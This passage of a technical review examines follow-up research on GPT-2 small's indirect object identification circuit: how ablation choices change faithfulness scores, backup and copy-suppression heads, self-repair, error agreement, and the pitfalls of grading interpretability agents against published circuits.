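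Researchers have nonetheless continued to use the IOI circuit as a benchmark. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls IOI the most-replicated task in circuit discovery and checks six algorithms against the published head classes. *S^3martCirc* (2026) grades circuit finders by the percentage of the IOI circuit they recover. Convenience is part of the reason. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the task because the answer is a single token, the templates are easy to vary, and earlier work is available for comparison. *IBCircuit* (2026) also chose it to allow a fair comparison with earlier methods.

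Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a better scientific reason. They call the circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, because its discoverers worked by hand, assigned heads roles at specific token positions and knocked out heads in groups. Most automatic methods test one head at a time. When the team ranked all 144 heads by testing each one alone, the four backup heads that most resemble name movers came between 15th and 128th. A method that relies on such a ranking can easily miss these heads, so the published circuit contains information that the automatic methods do not produce.

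However, success on IOI may be weak evidence that circuit discovery works on harder tasks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers deliberately picked tasks like this one because they are simple to define and study, which makes circuit discovery look easier than it generally is.

The circuit's fame creates another problem now that AI agents do interpretability research, because an agent that "rediscovers" the IOI circuit may be partly recalling it from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit, including its main head classes and some of the head numbers. The answer does contain errors. It credits the work to Anthropic, and it says the S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's logit, when they actually redirect the name movers' attention.

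## Faithfulness: how the score depends on the ablation

The claim that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference is based on one way of ablating the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues repeated the test in several other ways and found that small changes in method changed the score substantially. None of them worked on the original paper, but Arthur Conmy, who did, helped them understand and reproduce his work.

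### Six choices in a single test

Testing a circuit by ablation requires six choices. The right-hand column shows what Wang and colleagues chose for the test that produced the 87% score.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity: how finely to divide the model | layers, attention heads and MLP layers, neurons, sparse features | attention heads |
| Component: what to ablate | a node (a part's whole output), an edge (one connection), a branch (a whole path from input to output) | nodes |
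| Value: what to put in its place | zero, noise, mean, resample | mean |
| Token positions | all positions alike, or only those the circuit specifies | specific positions |
| Direction | damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | damage a clean run |
| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it | everything outside it |

The last two choices combine into four tests. Two of them measure whether the circuit is enough by itself, one by ablating everything else in a clean run and the other by restoring the circuit in a corrupted run. These two can give different results because a head's output, once restored in a corrupted run, can affect every later component, including through edges outside the circuit. Ablating all the edges outside the circuit blocks those paths.

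Wang and colleagues specified their IOI circuit by its edges but originally tested it by ablating nodes. This left connections between the remaining nodes active even when they weren't part of the circuit. The 87% faithfulness score is therefore for a circuit with more connections than the one in the paper.

### How the 87% moves

Miller and colleagues first ablated the edges outside the circuit instead of the heads. With mean ablation at the circuit's own token positions, the median score was well over 100%. This result is awkward because that test most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. A score over 100% means that the circuit's output favors the correct name more strongly than the full model's does, so the circuit must be missing something that weakens this effect in the full model. Variengien's causal scrubbing had recovered at most 50%, so tests of the connections in nominally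 the same circuit disagree widely.

Resample ablation gave a lower score than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically clear for nodes but not for edges. Ablating at every token position, instead of only those the circuit specifies, also lowered the score.

The faithfulness score was also consistently higher on BABA prompts, which name the subject first, than on ABBA prompts. It rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the average that replaces each head's output. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template. With so few, the average probably still contains information about particular names, which pushes the model towards particular wrong answers.

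### Two ways to take an average

The score also depends on the order of two simple steps. Suppose that a test has only two prompts, with these invented logit differences:

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided, which here gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first and then averaging the two shares gives 137.5%. In symbols, with $F$ for the circuit's logit difference and $M$ for the model's,

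$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F]}{\mathbb{E}[M]} \neq \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F}{M}\right].$$

On the real prompts, too, Miller and colleagues got much higher percentages when they divided first.

Neither figure describes the circuit well. The circuit's logit difference is too small by 1 on the first prompt and too large by 0.5 on the second. These errors partly cancel in the ratio of averages, so the 89% makes the circuit seem more accurate than it is. The average of the shares gives enormous weight to prompts on which the model barely prefers either name. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the share is 10,000%. The average size of the error, here 0.75, would avoid both problems.

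Small denominators probably explain the most extreme scores, which reached tens of thousands of percent on some single prompts. They less easily explain the spread among ordinary prompts, where the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should have low variance as well as a good average, because otherwise researchers may have tuned the circuit so that very high scores offset very low ones.

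*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still defines faithfulness as the ratio of averages, again with mean ablation, though it first subtracts the score of a model with every component ablated.

### Docstrings and sports players

Two other published circuits were just as sensitive to the choice of ablation. Heimersheim and Janiak had studied how a four-layer model with attention heads but no MLP layers predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. They specified their circuit by edges and token positions but tested it by resampling whole nodes at all positions. The circuit got 58% of the answers right, slightly more than the full model's 56%.

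Miller and colleagues found that the same circuit scored much worse when they resampled edges, and much better when they replaced edges with their means. Enforcing the token positions had raised the IOI score, but it sharply lowered this circuit's score. Much of the circuit's computation apparently happens at positions that its authors had not listed.

Newer models show the same sensitivity on this task. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds docstring circuits by patching in activations from corrupted prompts, then retests some of them with mean ablation. Accuracy falls to zero for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but is still 92% for a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B.

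The third circuit comes from Neel Nanda and three co-workers, who traced how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. In their test, they replaced the activations on edges with their means. When Miller and colleagues instead resampled activations from prompts about athletes in a different sport, accuracy fell to zero. With everything ablated, the model got about a third of the answers right under mean ablation, as expected from random guessing among three sports, and none under resample ablation. Mean ablation mostly removes the answer, while resampling supplies a wrong one. The result doesn't refute the original claim, because Nanda's team wanted to find where in the model the recall happens, not a complete circuit.

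### Two correct circuits in one known model

In GPT-2, nobody knows the true circuit, so a low score could mean a bad circuit or a bad test. Artificial models avoid this problem. Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training programme, describe a hypothetical model in which node A solves the task alone. Two other nodes always output +1 and −1, and the model adds all three outputs. The two constants cancel, so the model could do without them. But if a researcher ablates just one of them by setting it to zero, the total is off by one. Resampling the same node changes nothing, because its output is identical on every prompt.

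*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) made it possible to study real transformers with a known mechanism. It compiles a short program into transformer weights that carry it out, without training. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. An MLP layer marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks up to the current position.

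The head also has a direct connection to the input. Miller and colleagues checked the program and found that the head uses this connection only for information about positions in the sequence, which is the same for every prompt. Resampling the connection from a prompt such as z, w, w, y, x leaves this information unchanged, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, so the head fails and the connection seems essential. The two methods therefore define different correct circuits for the same model and prompts.

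This had already distorted a comparison of search algorithms. Conmy and colleagues used two compiled models to score ACDC and two alternatives. Their answer key listed the edges that each model needs under zero ablation, but all three algorithms searched by resampling or an approximation to it, and two ranked nodes instead of edges. None recovered the full answer key. When Miller and colleagues changed the key to the edges needed under resampling and made all three algorithms work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

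"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust" concludes that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher has fixed the ablation and the metric. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, it suggests zero ablation if the researcher wants to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 expect a name, and mean ablation if the researcher only wants to know how GPT-2 picks between the names. But the right choice depends on which information the replacement keeps, and for a mean that depends on the prompts it is averaged over. A mean over ordinary web text would remove the information that a name comes next, as zero ablation does.

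Nobody disputes how the compiled model works, so the conclusion is less sceptical than it may sound. The two circuits differ only in whether finding the position counts as part of the task, which a researcher can decide in advance.

### Are some choices better founded?

Some methods give misleading results whatever the question. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023), who had not worked on the original circuit, compared two ways to corrupt an IOI prompt. One adds random noise to the vector for the second "John". The other replaces that "John" with "Mary", which gives another normal IOI sentence with the roles reversed.

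Noise seems to break the circuit's mechanism. On clean prompts, the name movers give the indirect object 58% of their attention on average. After a swap, they behave the same way with the names exchanged. With noise, they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers. This recovered the full logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only about half (0.49) after noise. Noise also made head 0.10, which normally helps detect the repeated name, appear to hurt performance.

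Zhang and Nanda found a similar problem with probability as a measure. After the swap, the original answer has a probability of only 0.03, so no component can lower it by more than that. Negative name mover 11.10 lowers it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. The logit difference has no such limit, and it reveals both negative heads. They recommend swapping tokens and measuring logit differences, and using noise only when no suitable swap exists.

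These recommendations narrow the options but still leave more than one. Even with good methods, corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while corrupting the first two names revealed all three in almost every variant. The two corruptions trace different information through the model, so neither is simply wrong.

Miller and colleagues consider some choices settled. They say that researchers who specify a circuit by edges should test it by edges, and that those who specify token positions should enforce them. Later results in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) support the advice about edges. The researchers extracted circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models and found that keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised its accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.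 In the IOI circuit, by contrast, the stricter edge test had raised the score. Testing at the wrong level can therefore make the score too high or too low, so researchers cannot correct for it by assuming that the true figure is lower.

The choice between mean and resample ablation is harder. Resampling uses activations that really occur, but it can push the model towards one particular wrong answer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation and argues that it gives much more complete circuits than patching. The paper also lists the objections that mean ablation can put a model into unnatural states, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation the model needs. In its early experiments, even one part of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

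Some findings don't depend on the choice of ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers hurt performance about as much as ablating another task's circuit. They used zero ablation, and their conclusions held when they repeated the work with mean ablation. A comparison between circuits may be less sensitive to the ablation method than a percentage for a single circuit, because any general damage from the ablation affects both circuits.

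### The worst prompts instead of the average

The spread between single prompts led uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, to look for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. They tested the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. Neither researcher had helped find these circuits.

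They resampled everything outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions. The divergence is zero when the two give every token the same probability. For scale, if the model gave one token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that token 55%, and a divergence of 2.49 would mean 8%.

In one version, the replacement activations could come from any prompt. In the other, they came from a prompt that matched the original except in the details that matter to the task, as in the original studies. Each version used a million pairs of prompts.

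| Circuit | Any replacement: mean | Any replacement: worst | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Letting the replacement prompt contain a different place or object increased the IOI circuit's average divergence almost ninefold. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso justify this harsher version by arguing that the published explanation gives places and objects no role. But in eight of the ten worst cases, the circuit's top prediction was "them". Wang and colleagues only claimed to explain how the model chooses between the two names, so many of these failures are outside what they claimed to explain.

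The matched version is more damaging. In one prompt, Alicia and Steven have fun at the hospital and Steven gives a kiss to someone. The model predicts "Alicia", but the circuit predicts "Steven" by a wide margin. In all ten of the worst matched cases listed, the circuit chooses the subject, which is the error it should prevent. In four of these, the replacement prompt happens to contain one of the original names, which may contribute to the error, but the other six have no such overlap.

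The IOI circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic contexts may activate other parts of the model. This is only a guess, since their data had just eight objects and four of the ten worst unmatched cases involved a basketball. Their template also always names the indirect object first, and Miller and colleagues had found lower scores with that order. The greater-than circuit did well. Even in its worst cases with unmatched replacements, it made the same top prediction as the model.

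### A standard score

If the score depends on the method, researchers can at least agree on one method. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, fix the corrupted version of every prompt, because it largely defines the task. If the corrupted prompt contains a random new name, for example, the task becomes choosing the right name over that one. They measure faithfulness as

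$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the answers to the original and corrupted prompts, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated.

They also separate two goals that earlier studies had often mixed. Let $k$ be the proportion of the model's edges in a circuit. A search method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and gets two scores:

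$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk.$$

CPR measures how well a circuit performs the task, so a faithfulness of 150% counts as better than 100%. CMD measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the model's, so 150% is as bad as 50%, and a perfect method scores 0. The IOI circuit's high edge score is a fault by CMD's standard, which is the one that fits a claim to explain the model.

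These scores allow a fair comparison of methods, but they do not establish which ablation is best. For IOI in GPT-2 small, a fast search method called edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it used activations from corrupted prompts and 0.28 when it used means. Random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues point out that this advantage is expected because the benchmark also tests circuits with corrupted prompts. They also ran the method on a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, where they could check the edges directly. Means did slightly better on that model, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 for corrupted prompts, where 1 is perfect. The difference is small and comes from one model, but it suggests that part of the advantage on GPT-2 comes from using the same ablation in the search and the test.

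### Grading AI agents against published circuits

A published circuit that depends on its authors' methods is also a questionable standard for grading AI systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines this problem with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received the components of six published circuits and ran its own experiments to work out what each component does. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The agent seemed to do fairly well, but so did a version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments.

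Some disagreements came from the published labels used as reference answers. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time. Several heads in a circuit for tracking objects in boxes also did not consistently match their published roles. Nikhil Prakash, who led the original work on that circuit, co-wrote the new study.

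Agreement with the original paper could also be misleading, because Claude, like GPT-5, could describe the IOI circuit from memory and got most of the heads and their roles right. It never mentioned recognising the task during the experiments, and its explanations mostly used different terms from the paper. To test how far it relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the results were scrambled, so it was not simply reciting. Its accuracy barely changed at lower levels, which could mean that it remembered the answer or that the remaining real results were enough to find the pattern.

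The paper proposes an alternative test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, so a good grouping should put interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, Wang and colleagues' grouping of the IOI heads scored 0.21, while the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random groups scored −0.28. The published classes thus reflect real similarities between heads, but the modest score suggests that heads in the same class are far from interchangeable.

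## Completeness: backup heads, omitted heads and the model's errors

The IOI circuit failed Wang and colleagues' hardest completeness test, because removing the same heads from the circuit and from GPT-2 small sometimes left the two behaving very differently. Later researchers have looked for what the circuit lacks. Several groups studied how other components compensate for a removed head, and another group checked whether the circuit also fails on prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

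### Heads that take over

Researchers usually judge a head's importance by how much damage removing it does, but this can be misleading. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured an average logit difference of 2.57 on their IOI prompts. Removing all three name movers, the heads that copy the answer to the output, changed it by 0.28, or 11%. Removing them together with the eight backup name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

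Testing heads one at a time therefore underrates both groups. The name movers seem weak because the backups compensate when one is removed, and the backups seem weak because they contribute little while the name movers are intact. A backup that contributes nothing in the intact model would get the same score as a head with no role. An experimenter can tell the two apart only by removing the right heads first, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

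Gong and colleagues, none of whom worked on the original circuit, measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads $S$. Their score for a head $u$ is the increase:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's predictions when the experimenter ablates $u$. With the name movers as $S$, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. When the team removed other sets of three heads whose loss did about as much damage, backup heads outranked other heads 40% of the time, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

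The 94% is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and colleagues had picked the eight backup heads in much the same way. A score closer to the one they used reached 97%. Adding the top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24, which is better evidence because that test doesn't use the published labels. But researchers need to know which heads to remove first, so the method can complete a partly found circuit but can't find one from scratch.

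### The negative heads on ordinary text

The IOI paper describes the two negative name movers only on IOI prompts, where lowering the logit of the right answer looks like a fault or a hedge. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7 (L10H7 in its notation), on an open replication of GPT-2's training data. Arthur Conmy co-wrote both the IOI paper and this revision.

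Later researchers found that head 10.7 has one main function, which they call copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next, because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers that logit, without specifically promoting the wrong name.

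Some of the evidence comes directly from the head's weights. The team calculated what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token, and for 95.72% of tokens it would attend most to that same token.

They then stripped the head of everything except copy suppression. At each position, the reduced head could read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next, and could only lower those tokens' logits. To score it, they compared its effect on the model's predictions with that of removing the head's direct contribution altogether:

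$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{reduced}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

$\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The result was 76.9%. This test is much broader than any in the IOI paper, because it uses ordinary text instead of 15 templates. But McDougall and colleagues do not explain when the head suppresses a token strongly and when it hardly does so.

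Copy suppression also explains part of the backup effect. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. The two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Much of the rest comes from the backup heads, which normally attend less to a name that the name movers have copied. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

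### Self-repair outside the IOI task

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in several model families on samples of ordinary training text. Both had also worked on *Copy Suppression*, but neither was an author of the IOI paper. They compare the change in the right token's logit after ablating a head with the change in the head's direct effect, the amount that the head itself adds to that logit:

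$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and resample ablation removes all of it. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

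Part of this happens without any other head or neuron changing its output. Before the model computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by the new size enlarges everything that remains. For a head with nothing but this step after it, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

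where $S$ and $S'$ are the factors before and after the ablation. With invented figures, if the logit is 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that this effect made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Direct logit attribution usually holds this factor fixed, so it misses the effect.

Individual neurons can also offset the removal of a head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect on any one token, but which neurons these are varies from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

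The study also changes the description of the backup heads. On general text, some of them copy names even with the name movers intact. They also copy names on IOI prompts when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that they are ordinary name movers that are usually inactive because other heads have already copied the name. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the model. But the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, also compensate when parts are removed, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

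Rushing and Nanda think incomplete repair seldom hides the most important heads from a circuit search, because a few heads matter much more than the others. Heads near the cutoff are more likely to be wrongly included or omitted. Rushing and Nanda also warn that repair can be complete on some narrow tasks, and most published circuits describe narrow tasks.

### Varying the strength of the intervention

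An ordinary ablation compares the model only with and without the head, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on after the ablation from a component that was already counteracting the head. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair mostly comes from components that were already counteracting the head. None of the three worked on the original circuit.

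To test this, they remove the signal by degrees. They take two IOI prompts that differ only in that the names have swapped places. If a component's activation is $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

At a dose $\lambda$ of $+1$, the component keeps its normal activation. At 0, it carries no information about which of the two prompts the model is reading. At $-1$, it has the activation from the other prompt and supports the wrong name. At each dose, the researchers measure how much a later head $r$ contributes to the right answer, and fit a straight line:

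$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If a head switches on only after serious damage, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. A steady negative slope means instead that the contribution grows in proportion as the earlier signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with this slope a counterweight. They developed the method on true-or-false questions in four larger models, where 68 of 81 selected directions had a reliable slope.

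For the IOI test, they varied name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together, using 300 pairs of prompts at each dose. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, so they can respond to the change. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.127. The third name mover, 10.0, had a slope of −0.055, so it partly backs up the other two.

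Two of the remaining heads barely responded. The third, negative name mover 11.10, responded nonlinearly. When the researchers varied 10.7 along with the name movers, its response became almost linear (the $R^2$ of a linear fit rose from 0.41 to 0.97), so it seems to receive much of the signal through 10.7.

On the same scale, mean ablation of the two name movers corresponds to a dose of about 0 for the typical pair, as intended. But the dose fell outside the range from $-1$ to $+1$, beyond either of the activations that the pair itself produces, in 40% of pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. An ablation that is neutral on average can therefore push strongly in one direction on a particular prompt.

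The counterweight description is convincing for head 10.7 because *Copy Suppression* had already shown that the head lowers the predicted name's score in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues have a weaker case for the backup heads. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the name movers' signal fades, which a backup should also do. Each point on the line is an average over many pairs, so heads that switch on at different doses on different prompts could also produce a nearly straight line. The extra doses used to check the lines fell between the fitted ones, where almost any smooth curve would predict well. On the true-or-false task, a quadratic curve predicted the results at these extra doses better than the line did. The experiment shows a gradual average response, which could come from either weakening suppression or increasing copying.

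### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Backup heads matter mostly when an experimenter damages the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked for parts missing from the circuit that matter even when the model is intact. None of them had worked on the original circuit. They reasoned that an explanation of the model's behaviour should account for its mistakes as well as its successes.

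For a prompt $x$, let $y(x)$ be the right answer, $\hat y_M(x)$ the model's choice and $\hat y_C(x)$ the circuit's choice. The researchers calculate two rates:

$$A_{\text{ok}} = \Pr[\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M = y], \qquad A_{\text{err}} = \Pr[\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M \neq y]$$

$A_{\text{ok}}$ is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives. $A_{\text{err}}$ is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. The IOI task has only two candidate names, so reproducing an error means giving the subject's name.

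A single agreement rate would hide the model's errors because they are rare. GPT-2 small scored the subject above the correct name on only 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so a program that always chose the correct name would agree with it 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

The table compares the published circuit with three found by automatic methods. Each column gives the percentage of prompts on which the circuit agrees with the model.

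| IOI circuit | Correct, mean ablation | Errors, mean ablation | Correct, resample ablation | Errors, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

Under mean ablation, every circuit reproduces nearly all of the model's correct answers but fewer than half of its errors. The automatic methods all select circuits to match the model's output probabilities, whether the model is right or wrong. Even so, under mean ablation the Edge Pruning circuit favoured the right name about 49% more strongly than the full model did, which would remove many errors where the model only narrowly preferred the wrong name.

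The higher error agreement under resampling is partly misleading. A circuit that chose between the two names at random would agree with the model on 50% of its errors and 50% of its correct answers. Under resampling, both of the published circuit's figures move toward 50%.

IOI errors are rare in the data used to find the circuits, but this does not fully explain the gap between correct answers and errors. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 gave wrong answers to 38.4% of the prompts used to find a circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges still matched 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors. But on the task of completing Python documentation, one EAP-IG circuit matched more errors (69.4%) than correct answers (65.6%) under mean ablation.

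### Tracing a wrong answer

To find out what the published IOI circuit lacks, Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position outside it. They rewarded additions that reproduced more of the model's errors and penalised any that lost too many correct answers. The search added 63 combinations to the original circuit's 26. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement with the model on its errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on its correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

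This test set had only 225 errors. The extension reproduced 137 more of them but lost 106 correct answers, so overall agreement hardly changed. But random extensions of a similar structure reached only 17% to 41% agreement on the errors. Adding a constant to the subject's logit in the original circuit, set so that correct agreement fell by the same amount, reproduced 20.4% of the errors. Under resample ablation, the extension raised error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%, whereas a general push towards the subject would not improve both.

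In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, and the text ends with "Courtney gave a bone to". The answer should be "Sara", and the published circuit gets this right, but GPT-2 small gives a higher probability to "Courtney". With the additional heads, the circuit does too.

The added heads bring in information about the object, here the bone, which changes what the S-inhibition heads read at the second "Courtney". The S-inhibition heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Their altered output changes the name movers' queries, so the name movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

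The team checked this route on all 137 newly reproduced errors. They inserted only the altered S-inhibition signal from the extended circuit into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, which then made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the prompts. They also replaced the information that the added heads carried from the object with information from a version of the sentence about a snack. This restored the right answer on 107 prompts. When they repeated the swap but kept the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely through the S-inhibition heads, but also by other routes. It is not known why a bone causes these errors.

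Some errors also involve the representation of the right name. The published circuit leaves out five first-layer heads at that name's position, and these heads alter the keys that later heads match against. In an example with Katie and Vanessa, where "Katie" is the right answer, a name mover then retrieves less from "Katie" and a negative name mover retrieves more. Changing only these keys in the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

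These traces also explain why a nearly faithful circuit can be incomplete. The published rule, which is to output the name that appears only once, always gives the right answer, regardless of the object. In the traced errors, the S-inhibition heads and name movers still function as published, but they receive inputs changed by heads outside the circuit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had already found that the circuit performs especially badly with certain objects.

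### How much the missing errors matter

Part of the gap between correct answers and errors comes from prompts on which the model gives its top two names nearly equal scores. On these prompts, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the order of the names, and the model's errors may be especially common among them. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct answer that had a similar margin between the top two names.

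Matching made a large difference in some cases. For a circuit in Llama-3.1 on science questions, agreement with the model was 80.0% on all correct answers but 46.7% on the matched ones, which is lower than the 54.9% on errors. For the EAP-IG circuit on IOI, matching cut the gap between correct answers and errors under resampling from 46 to 22 points. Matching made little difference to the published IOI circuit under mean ablation, because that circuit consistently favours the correct name even on close calls. It still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors.

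Most attempts to fix the problem without adding heads worked poorly. The researchers ran ACDC again with errors given half of the total weight in the search. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the error rate in the main test set, the new circuit would reproduce about 245 more of the model's errors per 100,000 prompts, but about 7,600 fewer of its correct answers. They also tried filling in the ablated parts with activations from prompts that the model gets wrong. This reproduced more errors, but shifting the output towards the subject's name reproduced at least as many, with about the same loss of correct answers. Higher error agreement may therefore show only that a circuit has become more likely to choose the subject.

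The 63-node extension passed that test, but it is less certain that it reduces correct agreement only slightly. On another 5,200 prompts, the drop was 0.85 points, above the researchers' limit of 0.5. They traced errors for only one circuit, and the extended version still misses a quarter of the errors.

The number of errors to explain depends on the prompts and the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a small audit from May 2026, reports that GPT-2 small got only 79.7% of 300 IOI prompts right. It counted a prompt as right only if the first word the model generated was the correct name, so any other word, such as "the", was a failure. The audit describes its result as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but their figure was 99.3%, and they compared only the logits of the two names.

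The failures again depended heavily on the object: the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. Since "gave the keys to" is often followed by "the", many of these failures may not be evidence about how the model chooses between two names. Across five random samples of prompts, accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%, and the failure rate for "the keys" was always at least 75%.

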